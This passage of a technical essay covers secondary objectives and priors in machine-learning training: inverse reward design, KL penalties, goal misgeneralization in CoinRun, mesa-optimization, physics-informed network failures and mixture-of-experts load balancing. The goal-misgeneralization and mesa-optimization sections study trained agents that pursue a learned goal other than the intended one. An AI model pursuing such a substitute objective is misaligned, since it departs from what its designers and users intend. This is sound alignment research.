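where β measures how good the designer is at this. Suppose the designer can write one of two rewards, which lead to behaviour truly worth 10 and 8. With β = 1 the designer writes the better one with probability 0.88, and with β = 3 with probability 0.998. With β = 0 the choice is random, so the stated reward contains no information about what the designer wants.

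The robot combines this formula with a prior over true rewards. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She tests her reward on a map of grass and dirt and forgets about lava, which the robot later encounters. On her map, a reward that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour as one that ignores it. Her choice therefore gives the robot no evidence about lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

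The robot also needs a way to act on this uncertainty. Suppose a short route across lava is worth 60 if lava is good and −40 if it is bad, with equal probability, while a detour is worth 8 either way. The short route has the higher average value, 10, so a robot that maximises the average drives into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot sample plausible rewards and choose the route with the best worst-case result, which here is the detour.

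The first test used simulated maps that contained no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. A robot using the method entered lava squares less often than one that took the reward literally. In a second test, two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but on lava one of them reported a target. The robot had no reason to trust either sensor more, so it went to a target on which both agreed. The task became much harder when the designer's reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

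The drawback of this caution is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. The method also works only if the prior gives some probability to a reward close to the true one, and the researchers considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, adds that the robot must know the training environment, the rewards the designer could have written and how the designer expected the robot to learn from them.

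The result depends most on the model of the designer. The formula allows for random mistakes, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic ones to future work. A negative β would describe a designer who tends to write the worse reward, and the robot would then infer the opposite preferences from the same statement. Under the formula, the firm's figure of two minutes per light contains no information, because any other figure would have fitted the firm's records equally well. That is right if the firm found the number by trial and error on those records, but if the drivers estimated it from their own waits, the formula discards real evidence. The model matters less when there are more testing environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats each reward as a separate observation.

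### The starting model as a prior

Developers of language models often use a whole model as the prior. When they refine a model by reinforcement learning, the main objective is the reward for its answers. The secondary objective is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and expresses the belief that the starting model already writes sensible text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

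log (π(y) / π₀(y))

over the answers y that the trained model writes, where π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to an answer and π₀(y) is the starting model's. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence

This β is the weight on the penalty and has nothing to do with the designer's skill in inverse reward design.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible π in a few lines. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each π(y) must be zero once a constant c has enforced that the probabilities add up to one:

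r(y) − β (log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + c = 0

Solving for π(y) shows that it is proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The table applies this to a question with four possible answers.

| Answer | Reward | Starting model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 90% | 73.9% | 42.6% | 0.00002% |
| B | 1 | 9% | 20.1% | 31.5% | 0.04% |
| C | 2 | 1% | 6.1% | 25.9% | 99.96% |
| D | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

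Answer D has by far the highest reward but never appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the penalty makes it impossible to give any probability to an answer that has zero probability under the starting model. Real language models rarely give an answer a probability of exactly zero, but the probability can be so small that training never samples the answer.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the formula is Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence of π from the resulting distribution, π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the same mathematics underlies variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian results. Training with the penalty therefore fits π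 to a whole distribution of answers rather than to the single best answer.

Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, because nobody wants a model that can write only one text. The penalty prevents this but lowers the average reward at any positive β, since worse answers keep some probability. It is therefore never exact, although a small secondary reward can be. The entropy reward is the special case in which the starting model treats all answers as equally likely, and it is inexact for the same reason.

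Even under the Bayesian reading, the penalty behaves differently from the drivers' estimate. If β stays fixed, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), whether the reward is based on a hundred human judgements or a million. The designer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such choices.

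### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have dropped the penalty. *DAPO* (2025) argues that such a model has to move far from its starting point, so there is no reason to hold it back. DAPO also rewards correct final answers directly instead of using a learned reward model, which leaves fewer errors to exploit. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, lists several other projects that got strong results without the penalty and two that did well with it. One project, Skywork-OR1, compared training with and without the penalty and found that the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its score on the AIME mathematics competition hardly improved.

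Other experiments favour keeping the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) reports a trade-off for a model that handles both images and text. Without the penalty, the model scored higher on a mathematical reasoning test at most points in training but consistently lower on general tests. The paper attributes the lower scores to forgetting.

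These results conflict less if the value of the prior depends on how good the starting model is. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that the penalty preserves variety and helps on new problems when the starting model is capable, but holds back learning when it is weak. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compared the penalty at β = 0.3 with replay, which retrains the model on correct solutions it has already found, and saw a large difference between tasks with a model of half a billion parameters.

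| Task | Method | Variety of solutions | Problems solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

The starting model already had a variety of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so the penalty for moving away from it preserved useful variety. The same penalty prevented most of the learning on MathIR.

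A developer can also let the prior change. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but from time to time replaces the starting model in the formula with a recent copy of the model in training, because otherwise the penalty dominates and learning slows. If each stage reached its optimum, two stages would multiply the original probabilities by exp(r/β) twice, the same as halving β. Resetting therefore weakens the influence of the original belief as training goes on, much as accumulating data weaken the influence of a prior.

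The direction of the divergence may matter too. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that the usual penalty left a model with a single style of solution, while the forward version, which averages over the starting model's answers instead of the trained model's, preserved several. Suppose the starting model uses two styles equally often and the trained model uses one of them 99 per cent of the time. The usual penalty is then 0.64 and the forward penalty is 1.61. As the second style disappears, the usual penalty approaches 0.69, while the forward penalty grows without limit. Under the formula for the optimum, two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio, which does not support the paper's claim that the usual penalty in theory forces the model towards one solution. The loss of variety more likely comes from small differences in reward or from the training process.

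It is also unclear how much the penalty helps beyond stopping training early. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit penalties often made little difference compared with ending training at a chosen distance from the starting model. At the same distance, the penalties produced more measured reward but no more of what the designers wanted. As late as December 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators* described a lack of experiments on how the penalty's design affects a model's later performance.

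### Applying the designer's costs after training

Some beliefs do not have to be used in training. A hospital may believe that missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to multiply the loss on pneumonia images by 99 during training. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, compares this with training on the ordinary loss and applying the 99-to-1 weighting afterwards.

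The adjustment takes one line. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of q, the adjusted figure is

99q / (99q + 1 − q)

A probability of 1 per cent becomes 50 per cent, and 5 per cent becomes 84 per cent. A model trained on the weighted loss should output the same values if it has learned the true probability q, so the two methods differ only in what the model learns.

The researchers used 91,324 chest X-rays, each with one disease label or none, and trained a 121-layer network on 70 per cent of them. They also adapted an image model to the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 collections of small pictures. In each case they gave one class 99 times the weight of the others and trained five times with each method. The table gives average results on test images. The weighted loss is the first method's training objective. The last two columns give a classification score, which counts each correct classification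 by the weight of its class and each wrong one as zero. The researchers scaled the weights so that both methods had the same expected loss at the start of training. As a result, the X-ray scores are not shares of images, and only the comparison between the methods is meaningful.

| Emphasised class | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs afterwards | Classification score, costs in training | Classification score, costs afterwards |
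|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the costs after training gave a lower weighted loss for every class, even though the other method was trained on that loss. For every class except infiltration, the worst run with costs applied afterwards beat the best run of the other method. Decisions improved little or not at all. Autor and colleagues report each run at its best point on the test images, which inflates the results of both methods, but they used the same procedure for each.

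They explain the result by distinguishing choosing a label from learning to tell images apart. The weights correctly push the model toward the less serious error, but they can also reduce how much the loss falls when the model learns to tell images apart. Suppose the model gives a group of images a 50 per cent chance of pneumonia, then learns to split the group into halves with chances of 40 and 60 per cent. With only two classes and weights that add up to the same total as in the ordinary loss, the split lowers the weighted loss by only about a twenty-fifth as much as it lowers the ordinary loss. The weighted model would label nearly all of these images pneumonia with or without the split, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the difference.

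The explanation is plausible but untested. In the two-class case, the weighted loss rewards learning more than the ordinary loss does when the probability is below 1 per cent, and only 0.3 per cent of the training X-rays showed pneumonia. The largest relative gain came on CIFAR-10, where the model was almost always right and most probabilities were presumably extreme. Noise could also contribute. With a weight of 99, the roughly 190 pneumonia images in the training set make up 23 per cent of the total weight, so chance features of those few images affect the model more. Autor and colleagues respond to a similar suggestion by arguing that, if it were true, the ordinary model would do better without any adjustment, and it did not. But an unadjusted model ignores the costs, so it could do worse for that reason even if its probabilities were less noisy.

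Adjusting the model's answers after training keeps the designer's preferences from affecting what the model learns, so the hospital can change the ratio from 99 to 50 without retraining. The method needs reasonably accurate probabilities and a preference that depends only on the possible outcomes. It would not help the delivery firm with its motorway trips, because the firm's model never learned how long those trips take, and applying a preference to its answers would not correct that.

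## When the secondary target is learned instead

In the delivery firm's model, the drivers' figure replaced the belief. A model can also learn the secondary target instead of the main goal. These substitutions have different causes, and a designer needs different measurements to detect them.

### How a secondary target can replace the main goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training happens to be red, so an agent that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for anything red. If the doors are later blue and the mazes contain other red objects, only the agent that heads for doors still finds them.

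Suppose the designer had noticed the colour and added a small secondary reward for approaching red things. The belief behind that reward is true of every training maze. The agent can still learn the secondary target instead of the main goal if the two agree in training but differ in use, and the secondary target is easier to learn.

Reducing the weight λ does not prevent this. Both agents make the same moves in every training maze, so they earn the same main and secondary rewards, and their totals tie for any λ. Potential-based shaping does not prevent it either, because its guarantee concerns which policies earn the most, and these two earn the same.

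The outcome therefore depends on which behaviour training finds first. Red may be easier to recognise than a door, and the secondary reward gives feedback at every step, while the main reward comes only at the end. Once the agent reliably heads for red things, it reaches every door, so it no longer makes mistakes from which it could learn what a door is.

### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed that an agent can learn a different target from the one it is rewarded for. They used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. The levels vary, so the agent cannot memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end.

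The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one the designer rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers worked out how often such an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agent touched the coin more often than that, which means the coin had some influence on it.

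Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, even though an agent that always ran right and missed half of the coins in those levels would lose only 0.1 points out of 10, averaged over all training levels.

An agent needs more varied training on some tasks than on others. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to find coins in any position. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese randomly within a region around that corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

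Showing an agent cases where the targets conflict may also help, even if it isn't told which target is right. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the correct goal after further training, without reward information, on levels with the coin in a different place.

Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to a designer's belief about means. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed that ratio, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The researchers suggest that it learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than rewards.

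The agent's estimates of future reward are an unreliable guide to what it will do. The CoinRun agent had an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, which it had learned to associate with reward. But the actor had learned to move right, and it walked through the wall all 114 times it got there.

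### Whether a trained system has an objective of its own

Hubinger and colleagues offer a more ambitious account of how a system could come to pursue the wrong goal. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but does not search for anything, so it is not an optimiser. Training is an optimiser because it searches through parameters. A trained network might also be one, for example if it compares possible routes before choosing a move. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser.

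Let B be the objective used in training, such as the main reward plus λ times the secondary reward, and let O be the objective inside the network. Training looks for the parameters θ that maximise

B(πθ), where πθ is the policy that scores best on O

The internal objective O affects this score only through the network's behaviour. Two internal objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training therefore get the same score, even if they would lead to different actions elsewhere.

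The inner alignment problem is to make O match B, and the outer alignment problem is to make B match what the designer wants. An agent that searches for red things when B rewards doors has failed at inner alignment. The delivery firm's trouble was closer to an outer failure, because the firm put the wrong number into the loss.

In *The Inner Alignment Problem* (2019), a post based on one section of the paper, the researchers give several reasons to expect a wrong internal objective:

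- Many objectives fit the training data, and only a few of them also match the intended one elsewhere.
- A substitute can save computation. People can seek food directly, without working out each time how eating affects the number of their descendants.
- A substitute can be simpler to represent, so training methods that favour simple solutions may find it first.

Training may fail to remove a wrong objective even when the training data rules it out. In the post's example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp and not the button. But an agent that wants to press the button behaves exactly like one that wants light, so training doesn't favor either.

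The argument from the number of possible objectives is the weakest of the three. There are endless objectives such as "reach doors until 2040 and windows afterwards", but how likely training is to find one depends much more on the training method's biases than on how many there are. Those biases may favour the intended goal when it is also the simplest. Zhang and colleagues searched for a better-behaved language model that fitted the same data and were largely unsuccessful, which suggests that the real choice may sometimes be much narrower than a count of possible objectives implies.

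The argument about simplicity is more convincing, but its strength depends on the task. Moving right is plausibly easier to learn than finding a coin. Rohin Shah commented on the post that conditions favouring shortcuts make a network less likely to search, but make a wrong objective more likely if it does search. Evan Hubinger agreed with this as a general rule, with exceptions.

The account also assumes that the network contains a search and an explicit objective, and CoinRun provides no evidence of either. Learned reactions alone could make a network move right, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. In a small grid, they calculated the probability that a path came from an agent with a goal rather than from an arbitrary fixed policy. It was 0.9999 for an agent that went to the goal's old position and 0.07 for one that had memorised its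 moves and got stuck. The calculation separates these two kinds of failure by their behaviour, but it does not identify the computation that produces that behaviour.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) points out more generally that no trained model fully satisfies its objective, because models have limited capacity, data are finite and training stops early. This shortfall alone does not establish substitution. A classifier that mislabels one photograph in a hundred falls short of its objective without having learned another one. Substitution requires errors that lead towards some other target, as the CoinRun agent's errors lead it to the end of the level.

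### A true equation and a wrong solution

A secondary target can displace the main one even if the belief behind it is always true. The clearest cases come from physics-informed neural networks, which designers train to satisfy a physical equation. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, studied the convection equation

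∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, describes a pattern u, such as the height of a wave, that moves along x at speed β without changing shape. If the pattern starts as sin x, the solution is sin(x − βt). The network receives a position and a time and predicts u. Its main loss measures its error on the starting pattern and the conditions at the edges. Its secondary loss, with weight λ, is the average square of the equation's left-hand side, which is zero for an exact solution.

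The true solution makes both losses zero, so it is optimal for every positive λ. But the equation alone has many other solutions, including any constant, because both derivatives of a constant are zero. A network that outputs zero everywhere has a secondary loss of zero and a main loss of 0.5, the average of sin²x.

In experiments by Krishnapriyan and colleagues, training produced good solutions only at low speeds. The table gives the average relative error over at least ten runs. An output of zero everywhere would have an error of 1.

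| Speed β | Ordinary training | Gradual training |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.897 | 0.020 |
| 40 | 0.961 | 0.053 |

At high wave speeds, the network fitted the conditions at the edges but lost the pattern after a short time. Changing the weight λ altered the error but didn't solve the problem. A lower weight made training easier, but the result no longer satisfied the equation. The researchers also tried starting with a slow wave and raising the speed in stages, carrying the parameters over from each stage to the next. The same network then found good solutions, so lack of capacity had not caused the earlier failure.

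The secondary loss can be a misleading measure of progress. In *Mitigating Propagation Failures in Physics-informed Neural Networks using Retain-Resample-Release (R3) Sampling*, Daw, Bu and colleagues (2022) compared speeds of 10 and 50. The equation loss fell steadily at both speeds, but the true error fell only at 10. They suggest that the solution has to spread from the starting data to later times during training, and that this can fail if the network first settles on a trivial solution at those later times. *ProPINN* (2025) gives the related reason that, away from the starting data and the edges, the loss constrains only how the output changes, not the output itself.

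A network can also fail without outputting zero. *Curriculum Learning of Physics-Informed Neural Networks based on Spatial Correlation* (2026) cites a classification by Penwarden and colleagues that includes two other failures. In one, information from the edges never reaches the interior, and in the other it arrives distorted.

The physical equation is secondary in the formula, but the network needs it because the starting data contain no information about later times. The failure is more striking because the designer's belief is true and necessary, and the same solution can satisfy both it and the main objective.

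### A belief tested only at certain points

The designer believes the equation holds everywhere, but the loss can test it only at a finite number of points. This can produce the other kind of substitution, in which the network learns to satisfy the equation at those points but not elsewhere.

A network could output g(t) sin(x − βt), where g starts at 1 and drops to 0 between two neighbouring test times. Substituting this into the equation leaves g′(t) sin(x − βt), which is zero wherever g is flat, including at every test time. The network therefore fits the starting data and has a measured equation loss of zero, even though its output is zero for almost the whole period. If the test times are 0.01 apart over a period of 1, the equation loss averaged over all times is at least 50.

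Researchers disagree about whether real networks fail in this way. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, blame rounding. Computers usually train networks in single precision, which stores numbers to about seven significant digits. The usual training algorithm for these networks stops when its steps become too small, and in single precision this can happen before it reaches the true solution. Switching to double precision, which stores about 16 digits, cut the average error for a wave of speed 50 from 0.69 to 0.006. When the researchers continued training a failed network in double precision, its loss fell only slightly further but its error dropped steeply, so it had been on the way to the right answer rather than stuck at a separate wrong one.

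Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that the networks satisfy the equation only at the test points. During training, the loss at new points stayed high while the training loss fell. Their best evidence comes from an equation for vibrating strings. Xu and colleagues had solved it in double precision with 10,201 points, but Andersen and Matsubara's network failed in double precision with 144. It succeeded with the same 144 points when they added a penalty for sharp changes in the equation error around each point.

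Their evidence on the convection equation is weaker. They describe a training loss of about 0.1 as close to the global minimum, although the true solution has a loss of zero and Xu and colleagues reached 0.000005. They also found a case that fits Xu and colleagues' account. On an equation that describes how materials separate, the training loss and the loss at new points fell together, and double precision solved the problem. So both explanations may be right, and rounding may matter more when there are many test points and overfitting when there are few.

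He and Yuan (2026), in *Neither Precision Nor Architecture Alone*, compared two remedies on the convection equation at speed 50, with 10,201 points and the same five seeds for each version. One remedy was double precision. The other was a network that makes predictions for short sequences of times, with an added loss that penalizes differences between overlapping sequences at the same place and time. The table gives the median of the errors they report and the number of runs with an error below 0.05.

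| Network | Precision | Median error | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Single | 0.896 | 0 of 5 |
| Plain | Double | 0.077 | 1 of 5 |
| Sequences, no agreement loss | Single | 1.361 | 0 of 5 |
| Sequences, no agreement loss | Double | 1.312 | 0 of 5 |
| Sequences with agreement loss | Single | 0.386 | 2 of 5 |
| Sequences with agreement loss | Double | 0.026 | 3 of 5 |

Double precision helped the plain network more than the count of successes suggests, since three of the four failures had errors between 0.05 and 0.08. But the fourth had an error of 0.738, so double precision alone is not enough for these networks.

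Success also depended on the weight of the agreement loss. In a separate set of runs in single precision, no run succeeded with a weight of 300 or less, two of five succeeded at 1,000, and three of five at 3,000. Because the belief is true, the correct solution satisfies the agreement loss perfectly, so a high weight does not displace that solution. A designer who kept the weight small so that the belief stayed secondary would have concluded that the belief was useless.

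### Explanations from people

A model can also learn a stand-in for a belief when designers train it on human explanations. Ross and colleagues, for example, penalized a model for reacting to inputs marked as irrelevant. One way to measure this reaction is by the slope of the model's output, which is how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. The experts believe the input should make no difference at all, but a small slope at the training examples does not guarantee this.

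Suppose some chest X-rays carry a hospital's tag, and an expert marks the tag as irrelevant. Let z be 1 when the tag is present and 0 when it is absent. If a model predicts disease with probability

3z² − 2z³

its slope is 6z − 6z², which is zero at both z = 0 and z = 1. The penalty on every training image is therefore zero. Yet the model predicts disease with certainty whenever the tag is present and never otherwise. The expert's advice was right, and the model has satisfied the penalty while ignoring the advice.

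This does not mean that such penalties usually fail. Ross and colleagues found gains under changed conditions, which would be surprising if their classifiers had merely become flat around the training examples. A linear model could not become flat only around those examples, because its slope is the same everywhere.

Better results on new data still don't prove that a model has learned the belief, because almost any penalty can reduce overfitting. In an earlier example, noise put the lowest training loss at x = 1, while held-out data favoured x = 0.8. If the designer believes that x should equal c and adds ½(x − c)² with weight λ, training gives

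x = (1 + λc)/(1 + λ)

A belief that x is 0 gives the best result, 0.8, at λ = 0.25. A belief that x is 0.5 gives the same result at λ = 0.67, and so does an absurd belief that x is −10 at λ = 0.0185. A designer who tunes the weight would see the same improvement in each case, which shows only that x needed to be smaller.

The same doubt applies to the physics experiments. Andersen and Matsubara report that ordinary weight decay, which contains no physics, also made the failures disappear. In He and Yuan's experiments, the sequence network never succeeded on the convection equation without the agreement loss, but they did not test whether an ordinary penalty would have helped it as much.

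### Tests for substitution

A designer can check whether the content of a belief matters by replacing it with a false or random one. For human explanations, this means marking the same number of inputs at random. The weight needs tuning again for the replacement, because a false belief may work best at a different weight, as in the example with x = −10. If the random marks then help as much as the expert's, the improvement probably comes from the penalty and not from the advice.

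The same control can show that the available data cannot test a belief. For example, the delivery firm's model would fit the records just as well with zero or five minutes as with the drivers' two.

Another test is to remove the secondary objective late in training and continue with the main one. If the secondary objective has pulled the model away from the main optimum, the model should move back, but if it has only selected among equally good models, the main gradient is zero and the model doesn't change. The table shows this for the secondary targets the firm has tried. The motorway trip actually takes 20 minutes.

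| Secondary target | Main loss before removal | a, b before removal | a, b after removal | Motorway prediction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2 and b = 2 | 0.11 | 1.67, 1.67 | 1.5, 1.5 | 15 |
| Drivers' figure, b = 2 | 0 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 10 |
| Measured figure, b = 1 | 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 20 |

Removing the secondary objective therefore shows whether it was hurting performance on the main objective, but not whether the model learned the secondary target instead. The drivers' figure and the measured one both pass this test, although one leads to a bad model and the other to a correct one. An agent that had learned to run right because of a bonus would pass too, since it would still reach every coin in the training levels after the designer withdrew the bonus.

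To tell such models apart, the designer needs cases where the two targets disagree, such as a motorway trip or a coin in the middle of a level. If the loss measures a belief only at certain points, the equivalent test is to measure it at other points, as Andersen and Matsubara did. The designer can also train on such cases but has to hold some back, because a model may learn the right answer only for the cases it has seen.

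An agent's score on the training reward in new conditions can also indicate which kind of substitution has occurred. According to Langosco and colleagues, an agent with the wrong goal scores poorly, while an agent trained on a badly written reward still scores well but behaves in a way the designer did not want.

Disagreement tests work only for alternatives that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. They could discover this only because they had thought of separating colour from shape. A designer who adds a secondary objective already knows one alternative to test, because the model may have learned that objective instead of the primary one.

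## Secondary objectives in the training of large language models

Developers of large language models also add secondary objectives, and some have published the drawbacks. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has trained models with a loss that spreads work evenly across each model's parts and with a reward for reasoning in one language. In an experiment, OpenAI rewarded a model for reporting honestly on its own answers.

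### Spreading the work over experts

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Most of their layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion.

The router learns during training and can end up sending most tokens to the same few experts, so the others learn little. Developers also spread the experts over many processors, so an overloaded expert delays the rest. The belief that experts should share the work evenly is therefore partly about how to train the model well, since every expert needs training, and partly about computing efficiently.

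The usual way to express this belief is a secondary loss

λ (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the number of tokens expert i receives divided by an equal share, and Pᵢ is its average share of the router's scores. The sum in brackets is 1 when the load is even and grows when the router favours a few experts. Since fᵢ comes from a count, it has no useful gradient. Training therefore acts through Pᵢ and lowers the scores of busy experts most.

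In *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe DeepSeek's tests of the load-balancing loss at weights of 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and zero. Small weights left the load very uneven, and large ones made the model notably worse at predicting text, which they attribute to interference between the balancing gradient and the main one. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports the same trade-off in another developer's model, where a weight of 0.01 balanced the load better than 0.0001 but raised the main loss.

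### Balancing without a gradient

Wang and colleagues replaced the loss with a bias bᵢ for each expert, a number the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses where to send a token. After each batch, the method lowers the bias of every expert that received more tokens than average by 0.001 and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer by the same amount.

Suppose a token scores 0.60 for expert A, which is overloaded, and 0.58 for expert B, which is not. After 11 batches, their biases are −0.011 and +0.011, so the totals are 0.589 and 0.591 and the token goes to B. The model still uses the original score of 0.58 to weight B's output. Like the multiplier in constrained training, the bias keeps changing as long as the load is uneven, so the developer chooses how fast it changes instead of choosing λ.

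The table compares the two methods. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 9.5 means the model does as well as if it were choosing among 9.5 equally likely tokens. The last column shows how far the busiest expert's load exceeded the average. In the last two rows, the researchers used a softmax router, which makes each token's scores add up to one.

| Parameters | Balancing method | Perplexity | Excess load |
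|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Loss | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
| 3 billion | Loss | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |
| 1 billion, softmax | Loss | 9.604 | 94% |
| 1 billion, softmax | Bias | 9.599 | 3% |

The bias method balanced the load far better in every case, but it improved perplexity by only about 0.6 per cent on the first two models and 0.05 per cent on the third. Wang and colleagues chose the loss weight that gave the lowest perplexity for the third model, and a compromise between perplexity and balance for the first two. A well-chosen weight may therefore remove most of the harm to the main task while leaving the load very uneven, though the third model's different router could also explain the smaller gain.

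DeepSeek repeated the comparison on a model with 229 billion parameters, and the bias method did better on eight of ten measures. It raised the share of programming problems solved in the HumanEval benchmark from 40.2 to 46.3 per cent, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

The secondary objective still influences training after its gradient is removed. Each token that the balancing rule moves from expert A to expert B trains B instead of A, which changes what each expert learns.

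A hard constraint can distort the main loss. The Expert Choice method gives every expert exactly the same number of tokens. Because places are limited, the experts assigned to an early token can depend on later tokens, which the model is supposed to predict. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model could receive more than 50 bits of information per token in this way, when 15 bits are enough to identify the next token in a vocabulary of 32,000. In a test, they had the experts choose from 512 tokens at a time instead of 8,192. The main loss fell abnormally, by about 10 per cent, which would look like an improvement to a developer who checked only that loss. Shuffling the tokens between groups reduced the drop, which suggests that it came from leaked information.

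### Balance within a text or across a batch

Later evidence from DeepSeek casts doubt on whether the secondary gradient caused the harm. The old loss penalized uneven load within each text, while the bias method responds to the load over a whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains a mathematics text and a poem of equal length, and a model has two experts, one suited to each. The router sends every token to the suitable expert and gives that expert 90 per cent of the score. Over the whole batch, the load is even and the sum in the loss is 1. But within the mathematics text, the mathematics expert gets twice an equal share of the tokens and the poetry expert gets none, so the sum is 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 1.8. To bring it down to 1 with an even load, the router would have to send half of the mathematics to the poetry expert.

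DeepSeek tested a balancing loss computed over the whole batch. Like the old loss, it has a gradient, but it performed as well as the bias method.

| Parameters | Loss within each text | Loss across the batch | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.258 | 2.253 | 2.253 |
| 3 billion | 2.085 | 2.080 | 2.080 |

The numbers are the main loss on held-out text. They suggest that the old loss did harm mainly because it was a poor formulation of the belief. Experts should share the work of training, but the old loss instead required them to share every text, which is unnecessary.

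*Demons in the Detail* (2025) also found that balancing over a larger batch improved performance and let experts specialise by subject. When the bias method balanced the load over the full batch of 512 instead of small batches, the perplexity of a model with 3.4 billion parameters fell from 8.52 to 8.08. This difference is far larger than the one Wang and colleagues found between the balancing loss and the bias method. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) still warns that a balancing loss can harm the main task when its gradient conflicts with specialisation, which is compatible with either explanation.

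DeepSeek kept a version of the old loss in DeepSeek-V3, with a weight of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

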